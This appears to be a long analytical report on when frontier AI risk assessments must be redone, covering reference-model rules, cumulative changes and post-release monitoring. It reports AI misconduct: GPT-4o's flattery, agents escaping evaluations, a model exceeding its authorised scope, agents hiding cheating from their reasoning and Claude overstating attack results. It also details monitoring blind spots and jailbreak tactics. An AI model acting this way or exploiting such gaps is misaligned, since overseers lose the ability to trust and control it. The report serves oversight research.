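The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have completed a full assessment that found its risk acceptable. In the second case, the AI Office must also have its Model Report. The provider also has to know the reference model well, including its design, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risk unacceptable. The new model must then satisfy three conditions:

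- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light benchmarks of general ability and of the specific danger, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk has risen.

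The provider must leave a safety margin for measurement error and explain in its Model Report how the model meets the conditions. In return, it can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk before release and need not give outside evaluators free access afterwards. METR's template allows similar reductions but requires a full assessment of every risk on which the two models differ. It also adds architecture and deployment to what a developer must compare, which makes a new tool harder to overlook.

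The conditions have weak points. An older model can serve as a reference without having had a full assessment under the Code. The comparison of tendencies covers only differences the provider knows about, and a provider that runs few behaviour tests will know of few. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because testers discover a dangerous ability, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The model can stay on sale in the meantime, although such a discovery may separately require the provider to update the Model Report sooner.

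### Four changes compared

The table applies the dependency record to four changes. It assumes that the developer originally tested capabilities with refusals removed and no classifier running.

| Change | Capability tests | Behaviour tests | Safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small style update | Short automated set, to confirm that scores have not moved | Full set, because training for tone can affect honesty, flattery and refusals | Rerun jailbreaks against the model's refusals; carry classifier results forward if the answers look similar to the classifier |
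| Longer reinforcement learning run | Full set with new elicitation, because old prompts may not bring out new skills | Full set, especially cheating, exceeding permissions and recognising tests | Rerun jailbreaks, and test monitors and sandboxes against the stronger model |
| New browsing tool | Repeat tests in which search or live websites could help; carry the others forward | Repeat tests of actions, such as whether the model asks before submitting a form | Attack the complete product, including through hostile web pages |
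| Weaker misuse classifier | None, because the classifier played no part in the old results | None, if the old tests also ran without the classifier | Rerun the full set of attacks, then judge the overall risk again |

The weaker classifier requires the fewest tests, yet it may raise the risk more than any other change. The amount of testing depends on how many findings a change affects, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. A weaker classifier may hardly matter for a model below every capability threshold, but if the model is above one, the developer may have to restore the old classifier before doing anything else.

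A style update needs more behaviour testing than its name suggests, as OpenAI found in 2025. A developer makes such an update to change how the model behaves, so it has little reason to assume that old behaviour results still apply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an account of what had gone wrong on 2 May.

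The update, which OpenAI had expected to be subtle, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the scores and the users' response. None of its deployment checks tested for flattery.

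The user trial was a weak safeguard against flattery because the developer had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked it by measuring users' approval. A model that had learned to flatter could be expected to do well. A dependency record would have helped only partly. It would have shown that the reward signals had changed and that every behaviour finding needed another look, but it would have contained no finding about flattery to mark, because nobody had made one.

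The Preparedness Framework was not designed to catch this either. The current version, which OpenAI had issued ten days earlier, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still be unfit for release. That version also moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery. It also said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on human judgement even when the metrics looked good. It planned an optional early testing phase for users and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. The commitment to act on human judgement is the most useful of these for reassessment, because a test for flattery would not catch the next fault that nobody has thought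 to measure, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

### Reusing results across models in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are an easy case for reusing assessment results because they have the same underlying model. If Anthropic measures hacking ability with the safeguards removed, it can use the result for both. It still has to test each product's safeguards separately, since the two products differ in their safeguards.

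OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Terra is a harder case because it is an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, so readers have to work out which of Astra's results also hold for Terra. The EU Code's conditions are a reasonable way to do this, even for readers outside Europe. A sound justification for applying an Astra result to Terra would identify that result, show that Terra scores no higher on the same test with the same settings, and list the differences in training, tools and safeguards. METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good model because METR looked for such differences before relying on its finding about GPT-5.

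Behaviour results need more evidence than capability results, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI would therefore need new tests of whether Terra stays within its authorised scope, even if Terra were weaker than Astra at every task.

How much of an assessment to redo depends partly on whether the old result was reassuring or alarming. A developer that has found that one model crosses a capability threshold can assume that the next one does too, apply the same safeguards and skip the tests for that threshold. If the assumption is wrong, the developer has only protected a weaker model more than necessary. METR's template for biological risk treats a model as dangerous if it performs like certain models already treated as dangerous, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. A developer that wrongly assumes a new model is as harmless as the last one could leave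 a dangerous model without enough safeguards.

Even under the cautious assumption, the developer must check that the old safeguards work on the new model and that the model has not reached the next threshold. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. That is reasonable for a classifier that runs outside the model, but much less so for refusals, which the developer has to train into each new model.

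### Small changes that add up

Several small updates can make a product much riskier, even if the developer judges each one correctly. Suppose each update raises a hacking score by about 2 points, and a rise of 5 points triggers a full assessment. If the developer compares each version with the one before, it will see a rise of about 2 points each time, and the score will be about 10 points higher after five updates without having triggered a full assessment. If it compares each version with the last one that was fully assessed, the expected rise passes 5 points at the third update.

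Small losses allowed at each update can also add up. If a developer lets each new classifier stop up to half a percentage point fewer attacks than its predecessor, six updates could reduce the share of attacks stopped from 99% to 96%. Four times as many attacks would then get through, even if each new classifier had passed a non-inferiority test. The developer can prevent this by comparing every new classifier with the one in the last full assessment and allowing a total loss of no more than half a point.

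Changes of different kinds can also combine. As a rough guide, the number of successful attacks is the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that get past the safeguards, multiplied by the share of those that succeed. Suppose that since the last full assessment, attempts have risen by half, the share getting past the safeguards has risen from 1% to 1.5%, and the success rate has risen from 5% to 6%. The number of successful attacks is then

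1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 2.7

times what it was. If each team watches one of these figures and raises an alarm when it doubles, no alarm will sound. Somebody has to keep a single list of all the changes since the last full assessment and test the current product with all of them in place.

The EU Code appears to prevent the worst version of this problem by requiring that any reference model that came onto the market after the Code was published has completed a full assessment. A provider that skips part of the process for one new model should therefore not be able to use that model as the reference for the next. But the Code also lets providers disregard minor gains, and it doesn't specify whether small gains by several models over the same reference should be counted together.

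Comparing with a fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The developer must keep the old weights, scaffold, prompts and safeguards working so that it can run new tests on them. Once the product has changed enough from the baseline to trigger a full assessment, every later version will trigger one too, until someone does it. A team under pressure may then be tempted to make the latest version the new baseline without doing the assessment.

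The developer can save work by renewing findings one at a time. If only the hacking score has passed its trigger, the developer can repeat the full hacking assessment, make the result the new hacking baseline, and leave the biology baseline where it was. But the assessment then gradually becomes a collection of findings about different versions of the product. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases into separate parts for a similar reason, because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. In the GPT-4o update, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but combining them caused the trouble. So even a developer that keeps every finding up to date has to repeat the whole assessment on one version from time to time.

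## Watching for new risk once a model is in use

A developer can list only the changes it knows about. After releasing a model, it learns of new uses and attacks indirectly, through unusual patterns of requests, complaints, calls from regulators or outside research. Post-release monitoring means collecting these signals and working out which of them show that the earlier assessment is now wrong.

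### What a clean test record leaves open

If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests before release and the model never fails, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3 in 10,000. This limit comes from the formula used earlier for honeypot tests, which is roughly 3/n when the number of tests, n, is large. If customers then use the model 100 million times, it could fail up to about 30,000 times and still be consistent with the test results. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

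Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the developer produced its 10,000 tests by rewording 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the model reacts the same way to every rewording, the developer has only 100 independent results and the limit is about 3%. A fixed set of tests also differs from real use because attackers keep changing their methods until something works.

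Developers can narrow the gap by building tests from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, a second model imitates the tools' responses. This method covers far more situations than testers could invent, but flaws in the imitation can reveal the test to the model being tested. OpenAI also notes that detecting rare failures may take prolonged observation.

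Some risks must be managed mainly through monitoring. OpenAI considers monitoring better than pre-release testing for addressing many kinds of harmful manipulation. An influence campaign may consist of thousands of texts that each look harmless, and the harm depends on who publishes them and where.

### Automated review and false alarms

Nobody can read 100 million conversations, so software has to do most of the checking. Classifiers look for harmful requests and answers, and AI reviewers read longer stretches of an agent's work. These tools catch known kinds of misuse quickly, but they also produce many false alarms when real misuse is rare. If one use in a million is harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful uses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful use it catches.

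| | Uses | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 99,999,900 | About 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 points to a real problem. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes more than 8,000 hours.

A second automated check on the flagged cases can greatly increase the share of flags that are real. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are unrelated, 98 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so about half the flags are real. But two checks that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check lets through 10% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, about 10,000 remain, and only about one flag in 100 is real.

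The system OpenAI described in a post on 29 October 2026 has four such layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the first consists of activation probes, which are classifiers that need little compute and read patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then examines what the probes flag, and an investigating agent reconstructs the suspicious cases. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records. This comparison is valuable because a misleading transcript does not alter the logs.

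The probes may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. This sample will include common failures but may easily miss rare ones. If a new kind of failure slips past the probes 14 times, there is about an even chance that the sample contains at least one example. At 59 occurrences, the chance rises to 95%, and the reviewer must still recognise the example as a failure.

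A rise in confirmed cases per million uses, counted with an unchanged detector, is a more informative signal than a rise in the number of flags. Flags alone are a poor reason to reopen an assessment because they also increase when the model gains users or the developer installs a more sensitive classifier. If the assessment allowed for ten confirmed serious cases a month and the developer finds 20 with no growth in use, the probability of seeing at least that many at the old rate is about one in 300. A single confirmed case is enough to reopen the assessment if the assessment had ruled it out.

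### What OpenAI covered in October 2026

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, which began in evaluations where its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* gives the fullest account of the monitoring's coverage and gaps.

| Where the model runs | What OpenAI monitors | Who responds to a serious alert |
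|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Staff, at any hour |
| Evaluations and other internal work | Every evaluation and every setting with tools for those models, and most work with models rated above GPT-5.5 Thinking | Staff, in working hours |
| Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product | All traffic | Nobody immediately, because OpenAI has switched these alerts off |
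| Customers | Tool use by models above the "Critical" cyber threshold, through some interfaces | The customer; the system can also pause the conversation |

OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from running round-the-clock alerts for everything. The highest-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the real break-in. The company claims in The Tribune that this would have given staff time to intervene.

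The replay is weak evidence for that claim because OpenAI had already improved the system in response to the same incident. The agents also escaped during an evaluation, and evaluation alerts reach staff only in working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Some critical alerts already pause the work automatically. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would do so whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would make the timing of an alert matter much less.

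A real escape in September is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. However, that is one case, and an escape that the monitors missed would not appear in OpenAI's figures. The company measured all these times itself and has not published detection rates, so readers cannot tell how many of the monitors' flags are real or how many failures the monitors miss.

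METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has repaired most of the faults they found. Their test did not cover the expanded system, so OpenAI's own account is still the only evidence of how well it works. On 18 November, OpenAI stated that it monitored frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, without giving a percentage.

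The monitoring of customers' use is the weakest part for reassessment. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review the cases this monitoring flags, although business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. If 50 customers each saw one strange incident and dealt with it themselves, OpenAI might never learn that its model had a common fault. OpenAI could reduce this risk by counting paused conversations by type, even without reading them.

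### Investigating accounts

Investigators can study everything an account has done and compare it with other accounts, while a classifier judges only one conversation or part of one. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's team gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The team works out what the people behind an account were doing and, if it can, who they are, and then bans them.

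In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for finding patterns in conversations without having staff read private ones. Clio uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts see descriptions of the groups. This can reveal a use that nobody had thought to look for. Because Clio leaves out very small groups to protect privacy, it is much less likely to reveal a lone attacker. Anthropic later used Clio alongside classifiers in misuse investigations, including one into a customer who ran influence campaigns for several paying clients.

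Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

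The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, so checks on single requests had little to detect. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. A classifier with only a 1% chance of flagging any one request has a 95% chance of flagging at least one in 300, if the chances are independent. But one flagged request among 300 looks like a false alarm until somebody examines the whole account.

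Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It improved its cyber classifiers and began work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks. Its report gives no starting date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. The report also does not mention a new risk assessment of the models involved, though there was a good case for one. People still directed the attack closely in an operation that Anthropic had identified in June, but by September they mostly gave approvals, so any finding that assumed close human direction was out of date.

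Investigations on this scale are now routine. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones mainly in how well they coordinate AI agents, rather than in technical skill. It updated its classifiers to reflect this.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The method used in the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, partly because anyone can now download similar software. Assessors should therefore reopen any assessment whose threat model assumes that unskilled criminals cannot run such a campaign, even if the model's test scores have not changed.

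Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). This is mildly reassuring, but both families reached customers only partway through the period, and investigators can count only the attackers they catch. They also see only how their own company's models are used. If a criminal plans an attack with Claude and carries it out with another company's model, each developer may see something too minor to investigate.

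### Signals from outside the company

Some developers pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. The rewards attract skilled people, and a good report gives the developer a method it can reproduce the same day. But rewards bring in few reports of slow or diffuse harms, and a finder may earn more by selling or using the flaw. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted. So a developer should assume that other people may already know about a reported flaw. A jailbreak that works for one question may need only a quick repair, but if it works across a whole field, such as biology, the developer should reopen every finding that relied on refusals or classifiers in that field.

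User complaints can reveal failures that the developer never thought to test, though users may not recognise a subtle error and rarely complain about help they wanted. To find problems that users don't report, OpenAI also uses AI judges to search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for places where the user's mood worsened. The judges then assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have caused the change. This method would probably have been poor at detecting the flattery in the 2025 GPT-4o update, because many users enjoyed it. Similar complaints from unrelated users are a reason to run a new behaviour test, even if each complaint looks trivial.

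Business customers can notice other signs, such as an unexpected bill. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an access key from a company and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The theft did not make the model more capable, but it undermines any finding that depends on vetting customers, because the developer had not vetted the criminals. A developer that learns of several such thefts should reassess its access controls.

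Outside researchers can test claims that the developer has an interest in believing. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes an AISI experiment in which models could exceed their authorised scope during simulated cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on an outside software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had described Astra as much more likely than Sol to stay within scope.

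The two findings do not directly contradict each other. AISI counted only completed attacks, so a weaker model that tried and failed would look better behaved than it was. According to The Next Web, AISI also tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The behaviour became much less common when the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. However, Astra often recognised in its reasoning what the limits were but still went beyond them. A result like this should reopen the finding on authorised scope, starting with how often each model attempts an attack. Outside research also has gaps, because researchers choose what interests them, often lack access to the newest models and may publish months later.

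Incident reports from victims, security firms and governments show what happened after the model's output left the developer's systems. In July 2026, for instance, Microsoft published an account of criminals stealing data from hotel guests through the WiFi. Anthropic's investigators saw the same method from the attacker's side, in the work of a Claude user whom they link to Russian espionage. The people who write such reports often cannot identify the model involved, and many victims never learn that an attacker used AI. If a report shows harm by a route missing from the threat model, the developer has to revisit the threat model, whether or not its own product was involved.

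News of rival models can warn a developer of risks in its own model before anyone exploits them. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the espionage campaign using Claude probably reflected how other frontier models behave too, which gave every competitor a reason to test its own. Launch announcements are less useful, because companies choose flattering benchmarks and say little about weaknesses. A developer should reopen its assessment if a rival's model supplies a skill its own model lacks, or if a similar model causes harm that the developer had thought unlikely.

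### The Medicare portal and the cost of delay

Warnings can arrive late even when the harm involves an official website. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, a government health-insurance programme. The access was discovered in August, and the government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred.

The delay has two parts. Discovery took 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August it occurred, and notice took another 10 to 40. Better monitoring would shorten the first part, and clear authority to notify would shorten the second. Legal deadlines for reporting an incident generally start when the developer learns of it, so they give developers little reason to find incidents sooner.

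A weekly review of flagged accounts might support a good reassessment, but it is too slow to stop some attacks. In one case in Anthropic's September report, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

### From a signal to a revised finding

In the invented example from the discussion of dependency records, a model solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks, its developer would act if it solved 50, and a classifier stopped 99% of test attacks. Suppose investigators now find an account that seems to have used the model to break into three companies.

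The first step is triage, which means checking whether the signal is real, how severe it is and who needs to know. Transcripts alone may mislead. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so investigators should ask the supposed victims whether a break-in occurred. Investigators should also establish which version of the model, which tools and which safeguards the attacker had, because these determine which of the risk assessment's findings are in doubt.

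If the signal is credible, the developer should limit access before it finishes investigating, even if the danger is not probable. It can ban the account at once, and for everyone else it might switch off the code tool or tighten the classifier for two weeks. The employee on duty needs the authority to impose such a limit alone, though lifting it can require approval from someone more senior.

The next step is targeted retesting. The testers rebuild the attacker's method, including the false story about working for a security firm and the division of the attack into small tasks, and run it against the same version of the product. Suppose the model now solves 54 tasks and the classifier stops only 80% of the attacks. The model has crossed the level for action, and 20 times as many attacks get through as the assessment assumed. If the model still solved 45 tasks, the developer could keep the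 capability finding and revise only the classifier finding.

OpenAI did much of this with a model built to work for long periods. After incidents during internal use, it paused that use and turned the failures into new tests. It also began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because a series of permitted steps can lead to a forbidden result. OpenAI found that improving the model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Developers would be wise to keep some incidents out of training and use them only for testing, since a model can learn to avoid the exact failures it was trained on and still fail in similar ways.

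The developer then writes down the revised finding and uses the dependency record to mark the conclusions that relied on the old finding. In the example, the overall judgement that risk was acceptable no longer holds, so the developer has to repair, restrict or withdraw the product.

Repairing the fault is enough if it lies in a safeguard that the developer can fix and retest quickly, such as the classifier. Restricting access is appropriate if the danger comes from one tool or one group of users. If the fault is in the weights and no outside safeguard covers it, the developer has to withdraw the model. It may go back to an earlier version, but it must first test that version against the new attack.

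Training the model to stop its misconduct needs particular care, because the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead. OpenAI has observed agents that kept cheating during training without revealing it in their written reasoning. The developer should therefore check the result with evidence that does not depend on the model's reasoning, such as network logs.

Finally, the developer should publish what it got wrong, which versions were affected and what it changed, leaving out details that would help someone repeat the attack. Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign about two months after detection, and its September 2026 report includes operations it may have disrupted nine months before. The company says it shared intelligence earlier with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Customers deciding whether to keep using a model also need to know promptly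 that its assessment has changed, even if the full account comes later.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for incident triage, root-cause investigation, longer-term repairs and reports to the authorities. It also says that risk assessments draw on investigations of serious incidents where applicable. But it says only that OpenAI "may" conduct a retrospective, and it doesn't specify any kind of incident that requires an assessment to be reopened. A stronger rule would require the person who closes an investigation to record which assessment findings it affects, even if it affects none.

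### Use that the developer cannot see

Monitoring can expose medical questions, business secrets and political opinions to the developer's staff. Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software do the first review, removing names and letting people read only the cases that meet strict criteria. Each measure also removes some evidence. In the espionage campaign, Claude kept working across sessions that lasted several days, and an investigator who could see only one session would have understood much less.

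Some business customers have contracts that bar the developer from keeping their data. OpenAI says its external monitoring follows these contracts, which can limit the context it has. A live check can still stop a plainly harmful request, but the developer cannot search past conversations when a new attack becomes known. The developer could count flagged requests without keeping their content, or ask customers to store their own logs and search them on request. It could also refuse to offer such contracts for its most dangerous capabilities.

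OpenAI monitors requests with tools made through its Responses API, but not those made through an alternative called Chat Completions. Finding no serious failures in the monitored traffic is therefore weak evidence that the rest is safe, because the two groups of customers may differ, and anyone who wants to avoid monitoring has a reason to use Chat Completions.

When a model runs on a cloud company's machines or inside a customer's own network, the developer depends on the operator to watch for misuse and report it. Their contract should therefore specify which incidents to report, how soon, and who can switch the model off. There is usually no such contract for open weights, but the developer can still follow public research, victims' reports and the modified versions that people post online, and test the most capable of those versions itself.
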